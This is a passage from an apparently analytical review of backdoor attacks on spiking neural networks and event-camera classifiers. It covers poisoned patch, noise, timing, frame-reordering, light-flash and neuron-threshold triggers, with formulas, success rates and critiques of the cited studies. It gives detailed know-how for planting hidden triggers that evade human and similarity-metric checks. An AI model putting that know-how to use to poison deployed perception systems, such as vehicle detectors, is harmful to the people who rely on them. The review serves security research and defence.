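Abad and colleagues also tried the least active region and the most common polarity. The attack worked best with the rarest polarity in the most active region. A patch in a common polarity blends into the events around it, so it is harder for the model to detect. Polarity matters less on easy data when enough recordings are poisoned. With 10% of the N-MNIST recordings poisoned, a 10% patch in the most common polarity still had an ASR of about 100%.

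The rule did not work on the gesture dataset. Abad and colleagues attribute this to its small size, because a count over few recordings may pick the wrong region. The rule worked on N-Caltech101, which has far more classes but also about seven times as many training recordings. Placing the patch in the least active region reduced clean accuracy less, perhaps because the patch covered less of the object.

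### A noise trigger from an autoencoder

The dynamic trigger is noise instead of a patch. A spiking autoencoder $g_\zeta$ takes a recording $x$ and outputs a noise array of the same size, which the attacker adds to the recording to get $\hat{x}=x+g_\zeta(x)$. The noise differs between recordings and between bins.

The attacker trains the autoencoder together with the victim's model $f_\theta$. The autoencoder learns to make the model output the target class $y_t$:

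$$\min_{\zeta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+g_\zeta(x_i)),\,y_t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|g_\zeta(x_i)\|_\infty\le\gamma.$$

The model learns the ordinary task and the backdoor:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+g_\zeta(x_i)),\,y_t\big).$$

The bound $\gamma$ limits how much the noise may change any single value, and it determines how visible the trigger is. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much clean accuracy counts relative to the backdoor. At $\alpha=1$ the model trains only on clean data, and at $\alpha=0.5$ both tasks count equally. Every recording appears once without the trigger and once with it, so $\alpha$ replaces the poisoning rate.

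This resembles the two-level training of the GTA attack on graphs, except that the attacker trains the victim's actual model instead of a surrogate. The attacker must therefore be someone hired to train the model or the model's supplier.

The formula also shows how the trigger can be so faint. A patch cannot be faint when pixels have only four possible values, but the autoencoder's noise is not limited to those values. If a recording contains only zeros and ones, adding at most 0.01 produces values such as 0.01 or 0.99, which no camera would record as events. This kind of trigger can exist in the array that enters the network but not in the event stream itself, so the attacker needs access to the data after conversion into bins to activate the backdoor. A victim who rounded every value to the nearest whole number would erase the noise.

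### Success and loss of accuracy

The table shows results for static and moving patches in settings that Abad and colleagues selected because both clean accuracy and ASR were high.

| Dataset | Accuracy, unpoisoned model | Static: clean accuracy | Static: ASR | Moving: clean accuracy | Moving: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 99.4% | 99.4% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 68.3% | 67.7% | 100% | 68.2% | 100% |
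| DVS128-Gesture | 92.5% | 92.0% | 99.3% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| N-Caltech101 | 75.5% | 76.5% | 99.4% | 76.2% | 98.5% |

The patches reduced accuracy more in less favourable settings. Abad and colleagues report losses as a percentage of the original accuracy, so a 5% loss on CIFAR10-DVS means a fall from about 68% to 65%. Moving patches caused losses of up to 7% on the gesture data and CIFAR10-DVS. The paper gives the maximum loss for static patches as 5% in one place and 10% in another. The smart trigger caused a loss of at most 4% in the most active region. Accuracy on N-MNIST barely fell with static or moving patches.

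The dynamic trigger's ASR was 100% on N-MNIST for every tested combination of $\alpha$ (0.5 to 0.9) and $\gamma$ (0.01 to 0.1), and on N-Caltech101 for most of them. On the gesture data, the ASR was at least 95% unless $\alpha$ was 0.9. On CIFAR10-DVS, the hardest case, a larger $\gamma$ raised the ASR but lowered clean accuracy, and a larger $\alpha$ did the reverse.

Abad and colleagues recommend a small $\gamma$ with a large $\alpha$. But with $\gamma=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.9$, the ASR dropped on the gestures and on CIFAR10-DVS, so an attacker who wants an invisible trigger on difficult data has to give up some reliability or some accuracy. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still describes the dynamic trigger as the state of the art and uses it as the main test for its defence.

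### What people noticed

Abad and colleagues tested how visible the triggers are by showing 25 people sets of four images from the gesture dataset, three clean and one altered, and asking them to pick the altered one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The patches were 10% of the image size, the largest size used in the main experiments.

| Trigger | Share of participants who found it |
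|---|---|
| Static patch | 50.6% |
| Moving patch | 73.3% |
| Smart patch | 84% |
| Dynamic noise, $\gamma=0.01$ | 4% |
| Dynamic noise, $\gamma=0.1$ | 96% |

People found the moving patch more often than the static one, although it was meant to be less noticeable. The figures for patches are hard to compare because they are averages over several positions and polarities. Smart patches were most visible in the least active region with the least common polarity, while participants tended to miss patches placed where the hand was moving. The attacker's preferred setting, the rarest polarity in the most active region, lies between these extremes because its position hides the patch but its polarity makes it stand out.

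The 4% accuracy for faint noise is below chance. If each participant made one choice, only one of 25 was right, and 25 people guessing independently would do that badly less than 1% of the time. The participants probably did not guess independently, as one clean image may have looked odd and attracted most of the choices. The result still supports the claim that people could not see the noise, but it comes from one dataset and few participants.

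The study also shows that whether people notice the dynamic triggers depends heavily on $\gamma$. Li, Liu and colleagues write that these triggers "bypassed all human detection", but almost everyone found them at $\gamma=0.1$.

### Why structural similarity can mislead

Asking people is slow, so Abad and colleagues also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images are. It compares small windows at the same position in the clean frame $x$ and the altered frame $\hat{x}$:

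$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat{x}}+c_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat{x}}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{\hat{x}}^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\hat{x}}^2+c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of a window, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$ the covariance of the two windows. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. Abad and colleagues compared each clean frame with its altered version and averaged the scores over all frames of 16 test recordings. The highest averages were 98.5% for static and moving patches and 99.9% for dynamic noise.

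These SSIM scores are close, although a patch trigger is obvious and a noise trigger can be invisible. One reason is that SSIM is averaged over all windows. If a patch lowers 1.5% of the windows to 0 and the rest score 1, the average is 0.985. Faint noise that lowers every window to 0.985 gives the same average. A person sees the patch at once because the whole change is in one place, but the average doesn't show how the change is distributed.

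Empty regions are another reason, and event frames have many of them. For values between 0 and 1, the usual constants are $c_1=0.0001$ and $c_2=0.0009$. If a window contains no events and noise raises every value by 0.01, the score is

$$\frac{0.0001}{0.01^2+0.0001}=0.5.$$

If a patch instead sets every value in that window to 1, the score is about 0.0001. SSIM therefore subtracts half as much for an invisible change as for the most visible change possible. This fits the results, in which SSIM fell most on N-MNIST, the dataset with the least noise, and changed less on CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101, where events fill more of the frame.

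Abad and colleagues conclude that event data needs a better measure than SSIM, and that a defender who relied on SSIM alone would miss many triggers. So a high SSIM reported for an event-camera backdoor is weak evidence that people would overlook the trigger.

### The same weakness in ordinary networks

Backdoor attacks on event data do not require spiking neurons. *Event Trojan* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) attacks ordinary image networks that read event data. These networks first convert the event stream into something like an image. An attacker could add a patch after this conversion, but often has no access to the data at that point. *Event Trojan* therefore adds events to the stream before conversion. The added events have the same form as real ones, so this trigger avoids the fractional values of the autoencoder's noise.

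Their simpler trigger, which they call immutable, consists of 100 events in a 10-by-10-pixel square, all with the same polarity and time in every recording. The mutable trigger keeps the positions fixed but adapts the times. The attacker samples 100 time stamps $\mathbf{t}$ from the recording, and a small network turns them into the times $\mathbf{u}$ of the added events. Its loss is

$$\lambda_1\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{t})+\lambda_2\,\psi(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{t}).$$

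The first term is the cosine similarity between the new and the sampled times, which the attacker wants to be low so that the trigger is distinctive. The second, $\psi$, penalises differences in mean and variance, so that the new times stay in a normal range. Reordering the times can satisfy both terms. For example, $(1,2,3)$ and $(3,2,1)$ have the same mean and variance, but their cosine similarity is only 0.71.

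Wang, Guo and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data and tested 22 classifiers, including convolutional networks such as ResNet and VGG and transformers such as Swin and ViT. These are four of the results on N-Caltech101:

| Classifier | Immutable: clean accuracy | Immutable: ASR | Mutable: clean accuracy | Mutable: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 85.6% | 96.7% | 86.2% | 99.7% |
| VGG-16 | 70.6% | 18.1% | 85.3% | 97.7% |
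| Swin-S | 74.9% | 21.6% | 89.0% | 99.9% |
| ViT-S | 50.9% | 14.7% | 47.3% | 87.7% |

The immutable trigger worked on half of the 22 classifiers, with an ASR between 65% and nearly 100%. It failed on the other half, which included all the transformers, with an ASR of 31% or less. The mutable trigger had an ASR above 94% on 20 of the 22. Where the immutable trigger failed, clean accuracy was often much lower too. If a model cannot detect the trigger, the poisoned recordings act as ordinary recordings with wrong labels, which may explain part of this loss. The paper gives no accuracy for unpoisoned models, so the effect of the attack itself on clean accuracy is unknown.

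On N-Cars, a larger dataset in which the network classifies recordings as showing a car or not, the mutable trigger had an ASR of at least 97% on every classifier. The immutable trigger's ASR was at least 95% on every classifier except the three Swin models, where it was 41–52%. Wang, Guo and colleagues do not say that they excluded recordings from the target class. If they included them, an ASR near 50% may mean that the attack on the Swin models had no effect, since there are only two classes. The immutable trigger's 100% ASR on VGG-19 is also doubtful because the model's clean accuracy was only 49%, and a model that gave every recording the same label would produce similar results.

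The attack works with different methods of converting events. On N-Caltech101, the immutable trigger had an ASR between 86% and almost 100% across five conversions, one of which records only the polarity at each pixel and discards the times. A noise filter that removes events without neighbours in space and time lowered the ASR on ResNet-18 by only 0.2 percentage points for the immutable trigger and 2.3 for the mutable one. The added events lie close together, so this kind of filter is unlikely to remove many of them.

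Changing only the times or only the polarities of events gave an ASR below 10%, although *T-Backdoor* (2026) and other later work built triggers from timing alone. Removing the first term of the mutable trigger's loss reduced the ASR to 12%. Removing the second term raised the ASR slightly, to 100%, and lowered clean accuracy by about half a percentage point.

Both triggers had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 1.000 after conversion. A white *BadNets* patch added after conversion scored 0.996, even though Wang, Guo and colleagues say users can easily notice it. They did not test their own triggers on people.

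The attack on a spiking network on N-Caltech101 had an ASR of 63% with the immutable trigger and 85% with the mutable one, lower than on ResNet-18. The spiking network was small and its clean accuracy was at most 56%, so the lower ASR does not show that spiking networks resist the attack better.

### Slowing a detector down

All the triggers above change the predicted class. *Event Burst Trigger* (Baek, Lee and Lee, 2026) instead uses patches and noise to slow down SpikeYOLO, a spiking network that finds cars and pedestrians in event recordings. Such a detector first proposes many overlapping boxes, then compares them and discards duplicates. The number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of boxes, so extra boxes can slow detection.

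The attacker adds a patch of events next to real objects in 10% of the training frames, or scatters events over the whole frame in two consecutive time steps. He leaves the correct boxes in place and adds many overlapping false ones. The model learns to propose many boxes whenever the trigger is present, and the detector then discards most of them. The step that removes duplicates took up to 38 times as long. If its running time grew with the square of the number of boxes, about six times as many boxes would be enough to cause this slowdown.

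Detection accuracy, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by less than 0.099. A victim who checks only the final boxes could therefore miss the attack, which matters for a vehicle that must react within a fixed time. A patch designed to imitate the events of real objects had much less effect, because it spread its events over time and did not make many neurons fire together. The attacker adds these triggers to recorded data, as in *Sneaky Spikes* and *Event Trojan*. *Flashy Backdoor* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2024) instead placed its triggers in front of the camera.

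## Triggers made only of event timing

An attacker can change only the timing of events, keeping each event's pixel and polarity. This leaves the rate frame the same, but a spiking neuron can respond differently. A patch or added noise, by contrast, changes which events a recording contains.

Suppose a neuron has a leak factor of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, and four events from one pixel each add 0.4 to its potential. If one event arrives in each of four consecutive bins, half of the potential leaks away before each new event, so it reaches only 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, and the neuron does not fire. If all four events arrive in one bin, the potential reaches 1.6 and the neuron fires. The rate frame shows four events at the pixel in both cases.

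Timing also affects a neuron with no leak, because the neuron loses any potential above the threshold when it resets. Ten such events, one per bin, push the potential to 1.2 in every third bin and cause three spikes. If all ten arrive in one bin, the potential reaches 4.0, but the neuron fires only once. A burst can therefore make a neuron without a leak fire less, even though it can make a leaky neuron fire more.

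Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, measured how strongly trained spiking networks depend on timing. They attacked unpoisoned networks by moving events in time, without adding or removing any. On inputs with ten time bins that stored only whether each polarity occurred, moving each event by at most one bin overturned 92–100% of the correct predictions, depending on the dataset and the network. Networks that read event counts were sometimes harder to fool, and the attack succeeded 46% of the time against one of them on N-MNIST. This attack produces adversarial examples and needs no backdoor, but the attacker must have the model's weights and compute separate moves for every recording, whereas a timing backdoor can use one fixed rule for all recordings.

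On some standard datasets, the correct label hardly depends on event timing, so an attacker is free to alter the timing. In *Is Neuromorphic MNIST neuromorphic?*, Iyer, Chua and Li (2018) summed events over time and trained ordinary convolutional networks on the resulting pictures. The networks reached 99.23% accuracy on N-MNIST and 78.01% on N-Caltech101, better than any earlier result they knew of. A network that takes only these summed pictures as input can't have a backdoor that responds to timing alone, because the trigger doesn't change the pictures.

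### Retiming recordings without changing labels

*Temporal Poisoning* presented what Riaño and colleagues believe is the first clean-label backdoor attack on spiking networks. In some recordings from the target class, the attacker replaces the time $t$ of every event with a new time $\varphi(t)$, leaving the labels unchanged. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker applies the same rule to a recording from another class. Riaño and colleagues tested three rules for a recording of length $\Delta$.

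The "concentrate" rule squeezes the whole recording into a short window of length $w$ that starts at $t_0$:

$$\varphi(t)=t_0+\frac{w}{\Delta}\,t.$$

In the experiments, the window is one bin long. If a recording lasts 1,600 milliseconds and has 16 bins, compressing its events into a window from 800 to 900 milliseconds moves an event at 400 milliseconds to 825 and leaves the other 15 bins empty.

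The "front-load" rule moves events towards the start:

$$\varphi(t)=\Delta\left(\frac{t}{\Delta}\right)^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma>1.$$

With $\gamma=2$, an event halfway through the recording moves to a quarter of the way through. In practice, Riaño and colleagues set the trigger's strength by choosing how many bins at the start to move the events into. In the main tests, they used the first 4 of 16 bins.

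The "shift" rule delays every event by $\delta$ and moves those that run past the end back to the start:

$$\varphi(t)=(t+\delta)\bmod\Delta.$$

The main tests used a shift of half the recording, so the second half plays first and the first half follows.

None of the rules adds, removes or moves an event on the sensor, so the sum over all bins stays the same. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the clean and triggered rate frames is therefore 1. Individual bins change a lot, with an average similarity between 0.20 and 0.26 on N-MNIST. A defender who measures how events are spread over time can detect the change.

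Whether the rate frame stays the same also depends on how the victim stores the data. Riaño and colleagues store event counts. If the victim stored only whether each polarity occurred, as Abad and colleagues do, compressing a recording into one bin would merge repeated events at a pixel and change the rate frame.

Dividing the recording differently could even remove the trigger. Riaño and colleagues use bins of equal duration and assume that the attacker knows this. *Neuromorphic Datasets Processing*, part of the documentation for the spiking-network library SpikingJelly, describes cutting a recording into slices with nearly the same number of events instead. Concentrate and front-load keep the events in their original order, so each slice would contain the same events as it would without the trigger. Riaño and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from their formulas. Shift would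 survive because it changes the order of the events.

### Success, accuracy and the position of the burst

Riaño and colleagues attacked a convolutional spiking network and a small spiking transformer on each of three datasets. They first trained each network on clean data and then continued training on the poisoned data, as might happen when a victim updates a model. The attacker altered 10% of the target class's recordings on N-MNIST and CIFAR10-DVS (90 recordings for CIFAR10-DVS) and 50% on DVS128-Gesture. Each cell for a trigger shows clean accuracy followed by the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over three runs.

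| Dataset and network | Accuracy, unpoisoned model | Concentrate | Front-load | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST, convolutional | 99% | 99% / 100% | 99% / 69% | 99% / 22% |
| N-MNIST, transformer | 99% | 97% / 100% | 98% / 99% | 98% / 0% |
| DVS128-Gesture, convolutional | 78% | 77% / 84% | 77% / 73% | 77% / 2% |
| DVS128-Gesture, transformer | 93% | 70% / 100% | 67% / 53% | 68% / 3% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, convolutional | 62% | 54% / 78% | 54% / 100% | 55% / 5% |
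| CIFAR10-DVS, transformer | 60% | 49% / 63% | 46% / 100% | 48% / 4% |

The concentrate trigger worked best on N-MNIST and the gesture data, while front-load worked best on CIFAR10-DVS. Some averages come from runs that differed widely. The 78% average for concentrate on CIFAR10-DVS has a standard error of 22 percentage points, which would fit two runs at 100% and one at about 34%.

At least on N-MNIST, the success rates come from the poisoning, not the retiming. When Riaño and colleagues tested an unpoisoned convolutional network on recordings with the triggers, it assigned at most 1.2% of the recordings from other classes to the target class. Many studies of attacks on graphs lack this control.

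On the convolutional networks, concentrate could work with very few altered recordings. On N-MNIST, 59 of them, about 0.1% of the training set, gave an ASR of 100%. On CIFAR10-DVS, 9 gave an ASR of 84% and 45 gave 100%. It needed more on the gesture recordings, where 9 gave an ASR of 16%, 29 gave 83%, and no number reliably gave 100%.

The result with 45 recordings probably depends on a well-placed burst. In the same series of tests, altering 90 recordings also gave an ASR of 100% on CIFAR10-DVS, whereas the table shows 78% for 90 recordings with the burst in the middle. Bursts near the start or end worked better on this dataset. On the gestures, the ASR was 82% with the burst in the first bin, 80% in the last and only 18% in the middle. A burst at either end leaves one long gap instead of two shorter ones, which may matter, but the experiments don't test this. On N-MNIST, the attack worked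 wherever the burst was.

A corner patch added without changing labels had an ASR of only 19% on N-MNIST, and plain patches are similarly weak in clean-label attacks on images. Concentrate may do better because it also disturbs the recording's ordinary content. It crowds the whole recording into one bin, which may make the features that identify a digit harder to use, as happened when Turner and colleagues perturbed images before adding a patch.

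The empty bins could also be a signal. The networks average their class scores over all 16 bins, so a network could learn to favour the target class whenever a bin is empty. The concentrate trigger leaves 15 bins empty and front-load leaves most of them empty, while shift does not create any empty bins unless the recording already had some. This explanation fits the results, but Riaño and colleagues did not test it either.

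The attack often reduced accuracy. With the concentrate trigger, accuracy fell from 62% to 54% for the convolutional network on CIFAR10-DVS and from 93% to 70% for the transformer on gestures. But the drops were about as large with the shift trigger, which created almost no backdoor. The poisoned gestures also came from only one of 11 classes, and a network that misclassified this entire class would lose only about 9 percentage points. Learning the trigger therefore can't explain most of the loss. The second phase of training may be responsible, since the networks went through it with all three triggers. The unpoisoned networks trained for the same total number of passes over the data, but a fair comparison would also have to train them in the same two phases.

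### Speeding up, delaying and swapping frames

In *T-Backdoor*, Miah, Vu and Bi used timing triggers with a dirty-label attack. Their attacker rearranges whole frames instead of changing the times of individual events. If $x^{(t)}$ is frame $t$ of the clean recording, counting from 0, the triggered recording is

$$\hat{x}^{(t)}=x^{(\sigma(t))},$$

where $\sigma(t)$ is the number of the original frame that appears at position $t$. For a recording of $T$ frames, the Rate trigger changes the playback speed by a factor $r$, and the Latency trigger delays the recording by $d$ frames:

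$$\sigma_{\text{rate}}(t)=\min\big(\lfloor rt\rfloor,\;T-1\big),\qquad \sigma_{\text{latency}}(t)=\max(t-d,\;0).$$

The brackets $\lfloor\,\rfloor$ mean rounding down. The Jitter trigger swaps fixed pairs of frames. With ten frames, the order becomes:

| Trigger | Original frames in their new order |
|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| Rate, $r=2$ | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 |
| Rate, $r=0.5$ | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 |
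| Latency, $d=2$ | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Jitter, one swap | 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 6, 7, 8, 9 |

Only Jitter keeps every event. Rate and Latency repeat some frames and drop others, so they can change both the total number of events and the rate frame. Miah and colleagues report that the total on N-MNIST changed by only 0.17% for Rate and 0.09% for Latency, which is surprisingly little for triggers that remove whole frames. Frames with nearly equal numbers of events would explain this, because replacing one with another would barely change the total. They used SpikingJelly, which can divide recordings into such frames, but they do not state how they divided theirs.

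The Rate trigger is also less subtle than an ordinary change of speed. With $r=0.1$ and ten frames, $\lfloor rt\rfloor$ is 0 at every position, so the triggered recording shows its first frame ten times and loses all movement between frames.

These are the main results, with clean accuracy and then ASR for each trigger:

| Dataset | Accuracy, unpoisoned model | Rate | Latency | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
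| N-MNIST | 99.3% | 99.3% / 100% | 99.3% / 100% | 99.3% / 100% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 71.0% | 71.2% / 100% | 67.7% / 99.9% | 71.4% / 98.8% |
| N-Caltech101 | 78.4% | 77.0% / 100% | 75.9% / 100% | 74.6% / 99.9% |

With 10% of the recordings poisoned, the ASR was at least 96% for every trigger strength that Miah and colleagues tried with ten frames. It was lowest when the Rate trigger sped up the recording by only 20%, which changes the order of the frames very little. Stronger triggers sometimes lowered clean accuracy more. On N-Caltech101, one or two swaps lowered it by 2–3 percentage points and five swaps by about 9.

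Weaker triggers needed more poisoned data. With 1% of CIFAR10-DVS poisoned, the ASR was 100% for the frozen recording ($r=0.1$), 76% for a delay of one frame and 52% for a single swap. With 5% poisoned, all three were above 98%. The number of frames also affected the ASR. With 20 frames and 10% of CIFAR10-DVS poisoned, a delay of one frame had an ASR of only 76%, probably because it shifts the recording by a twentieth of its length instead of a tenth.

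### Several target classes

An attacker can assign a different target class to each strength of the same trigger. Miah and colleagues poisoned 20% of the data and assigned delays of one to five frames to five classes. The average ASR was at least 99.5% on all three datasets. When they used five playback speeds instead, the average ASR was 98% on N-MNIST but 79% on N-Caltech101 and 66% on CIFAR10-DVS.

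Jitter was the least suitable. With three target classes on N-Caltech101, its average ASR stayed near 66% as the poisoning rate rose from 10% to 50%. This would be consistent with the attack nearly always working for two targets and nearly always failing for the third. On CIFAR10-DVS, however, more poisoned data raised the average from 74% to 99%.

One model can also contain backdoors for different types of trigger. Miah and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR10-DVS with five triggers (two delays, two speeds and one Jitter), each with its own target class. At a total poisoning rate of 20%, every trigger had an ASR of at least 95%, and clean accuracy was 68.4%. At 5%, the ASR was still above 96% for both speeds, but only 35% for the shorter delay and 19% for Jitter.

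It was harder to make the backdoor work only for recordings from certain source classes. To teach the network this distinction, the attacker adds triggered recordings from the other classes to the training data with their correct labels. With three source classes on CIFAR10-DVS, the ASR was 79–84%, but the triggers also activated the backdoor for 27–41% of recordings from the other classes. Accuracy on clean recordings from the source classes was only 50–54%.

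### Why a delay works when a shift fails

The Latency and shift triggers both delay a recording, but on CIFAR10-DVS Latency had an ASR near 100%, while shift had 4–5%. According to Riaño and colleagues, shift fails because it creates no new pattern of coinciding events for the network to learn. Events that were close together stay close together, except where the recording wraps around, and the network adds up its evidence over all bins. Latency's success does not contradict this explanation, because the two attacks differ in more than the delay.

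The most important difference is probably the labels. The latency trigger had the advantage of changed labels, which the shift trigger lacked, and shifting a recording of an airplane leaves the airplane easy to recognize. This is an inference from Turner and colleagues' argument, since neither team tested the same delay with both changed and unchanged labels.

Shift moves the end of the recording to the beginning and loses nothing. Latency drops the last frames and fills the gap at the start with copies of the first frame. Identical consecutive frames should be rare in real recordings, so the network might learn to detect the repetition instead of the delay.

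The way the camera data was made may further weaken the shift trigger. In *CIFAR10-DVS*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) recorded each picture as it moved repeatedly around a closed loop on a screen. *Extreme Early Image Recognition Using Event-Based Vision* and *Efficient Processing of Spatio-Temporal Data Streams With Spiking Neural Networks* both report six loops over about 1.3 seconds. Shifting by half the recording therefore shifts it by three complete loops, which leaves the picture in nearly the same place in each bin and makes the triggered recording look almost like a clean one. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, however, because shifts by other amounts also failed.

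N-MNIST has less repetition. Iyer and colleagues describe how the camera makes three movements in different directions, so a shift by half changes their order. Shift also had its highest ASR on this dataset, 22% for the convolutional network. But its ASR was zero for the transformer on the same data, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

Jitter helps separate the effect of the labels from that of the repeated frames. Like shift, it neither repeats nor drops frames, but it still had an ASR of at least 98.8% with changed labels. A network can therefore learn a trigger that only reorders frames. This doesn't prove that a shift would work with changed labels, because a single swap disturbs the sequence in more places than a shift does. Testing a wraparound shift with changed labels and a delay with repeated frames and unchanged labels would show which difference matters.

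## Triggers from light, neuron settings and federated training

An attacker can activate the triggers described so far only by altering the data between the camera and the network. In *Flashy Backdoor*, Riaño and colleagues instead activated a backdoor by shining a light at an event camera. They still poisoned the training data digitally, so the network was not trained on real flashes used as triggers.

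### Flashes in front of a real camera

Each pixel of an event camera stores a reference brightness and compares the current brightness with it on a logarithmic scale. If $I(t)$ is the current brightness, $I_{\text{ref}}$ the reference and $C$ a threshold, the pixel reports an event when

$$\big|\log I(t)-\log I_{\text{ref}}\big|\ge C.$$

After each event, a pixel takes the current brightness as its new reference, so a light causes events when it switches on but none while it stays on. The static patch that Abad and colleagues added to digital recordings has the same polarity in every time bin. To reproduce it with a lamp, an attacker would have to keep brightening the lamp throughout the recording, which would also light up the surroundings.

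A flashing light avoids this problem. Switching it on makes pixels across the sensor register a rise in brightness at almost the same moment, and switching it off makes them register a fall. The number of events depends on the ratio between the two brightness levels. If $C=0.2$ and a flash makes a pixel ten times brighter, its log brightness rises by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, which is enough to cross the threshold 11 times. A real pixel produces fewer events because it can't respond for a short time after each one.

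Riaño and colleagues developed the trigger in stages, using digital recordings with 16 time bins:

- The framed trigger is a patch that appears in only one to eight consecutive bins.
- The strobing trigger is the same patch with unaltered bins in between, which would give a camera's pixels time to adapt back.
- The flashy trigger fills the whole frame and leaves at least one unaltered bin between flashes.

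They poisoned 10% of the data and changed the labels. On the gesture recordings, a full-frame trigger at the start had an attack success rate (ASR) of 19% with one altered bin, 99% with two consecutive bins and 100% with three. A patch covering 30% of the frame needed seven bins to reach 100%, and a 10% patch reached 59% with eight. Small patches also gave erratic results. The ASR of the 10% patch was 63% with six bins but 16% with seven, and the six-bin results varied widely over three runs.

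The trigger's position in time also mattered. At the end of the recording, a full-frame trigger had an ASR of 25% with six consecutive bins and 86% with eight. Riaño and colleagues suggest that a late trigger leaves the neurons less time to build up potential, but they did not test this. Five altered bins with gaps between them had an ASR of 100% at the end, but they span nine bins, so this trigger also starts earlier than the consecutive ones.

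The effect of the gaps on smaller patches is unclear. Three 20% patches at the start with one unaltered bin between them had an ASR of 12% in one series of tests and 99% in another. Riaño and colleagues state the polarity only for the series with the 12% ASR, so a different polarity may explain the difference.

For the physical test, they recorded four people performing the gestures from the DVS128-Gesture dataset. They adjusted the camera's sensitivity and reduced the recordings to 128 by 128 pixels to match the original data. They made 89 clean recordings and 78 in which they flashed a household flashlight or a red laser pointer at the camera. They then tested networks trained with digital flashes in one, three or five bins. Each table cell shows clean accuracy, then ASR, on the real recordings.

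| Flashed bins in training | Both polarities | One polarity only | The other polarity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% / 32% | 73% / 38% | 53% / 65% |
| 3 | 72% / 98% | 73% / 46% | 60% / 61% |
| 5 | 70% / 90% | 70% / 44% | 50% / 66% |

The digital trigger with both polarities worked best because most of the real flashes also contained rises and falls in brightness within the same bin. If the bins divide a six-second recording equally, each covers almost 0.4 seconds, long enough for a light to switch on and off. The 98% average and its spread are consistent with two runs at 100% ASR and one at 94%.

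Light can also mislead a network that has no backdoor. *Can invisible physical events easily fool spiking neural networks?* (2025) describes specially designed light pulses that do this with high success rates. In the test by Riaño and colleagues, the flashes lowered an unpoisoned network's accuracy from 76% to 62%, but the network assigned only 9% of the flashed recordings to the target class, so the high ASR came from the backdoor.

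The attacker has to poison the training data and later get close enough to shine a light into the camera. Riaño and colleagues held the flashlight 20 centimetres from the sensor, at a 45-degree angle. From further away, its beam spread out too much to produce the trigger properly. The laser pointer produced the same trigger from different positions and distances, which makes it more practical. Riaño and colleagues do not report separate success rates for the two lights or for different distances.

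The attacker also has to time the flashes. The networks learned a trigger at the start of a recording, but a camera in use may produce a continuous stream, and the attacker may not know when the system starts each recording. Riaño and colleagues left tests with changing light, background movement and bad weather to future work. *BadSNN* (Miah, Vu and Bi, 2026) nevertheless describes such triggers as effective under varying lighting.

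### Changing the settings of the neurons

Miah and colleagues' own attack alters two settings of the spiking neurons during training and leaves the training data and labels unchanged. The settings are the firing threshold and the time constant, which controls how quickly the membrane potential leaks away. Engineers normally choose the threshold in advance and keep it fixed.

The attacker trains the network on all samples with normal settings. He also trains it on some samples from the target class with abnormal settings. If $s_n$ are the normal settings, $s_m$ the abnormal ones, $D$ the training set and $D_p$ the selected target-class samples, the attacker minimises

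$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x;s_n),\,y\big)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x;s_m),\,y_t\big).$$

This resembles the usual two-part backdoor loss, but the second sum contains unaltered samples with their correct labels. The network uses the abnormal settings only when processing target-class samples, so it can learn to associate unusual spiking activity with the target class. In most experiments, the attacker raised the threshold from 1.0 to 1.5 and left the time constant at 0.5.

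At test time, the trigger is a change to the input that increases the number of spikes. For photographs, Miah and colleagues raised each pixel value to a fixed power or trained a network to generate a fainter change. For event data, they added a random number between −0.03 and 0.03 to every value in the time bins and clipped the results to between 0 and 1. Most values in event data are 0, and clipping removes negative results, so the noise increases the total input. The attacker has to add this noise after the conversion into bins, as with the autoencoder noise in *Sneaky Spikes*.

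It is less clear why the network treats triggered inputs like the activity from training. A higher threshold on its own makes a neuron fire less for the same input, but the triggers are supposed to make neurons fire more. The network would have to learn that any unusual level of activity, not just a low one, means the target class.

The attacker must also choose the threshold of the finished model. The backdoor is less effective at the normal value of 1.0, and the model loses too much accuracy at the abnormal value, so Miah and colleagues tested values in between. The table shows clean accuracy, then ASR. The results for CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, are for the generated trigger.

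| Threshold of the finished model | CIFAR-10 | N-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 87% / 83% | 94% / 100% |
| 1.15 | 51% / 95% | 93% / 100% |
| 1.20 | 12% / 100% | 92% / 100% |

Unpoisoned models had a clean accuracy of 91% on CIFAR-10 and 96% on N-MNIST. The last CIFAR-10 result does not show a useful backdoor. Miah and colleagues include the target class when they compute the ASR, so a model that assigned every image to that class would have an accuracy of 10% and an ASR of 100%. The N-MNIST results are more convincing because accuracy stayed high, but Miah and colleagues report no test of the same noise on an unpoisoned model with the same threshold.

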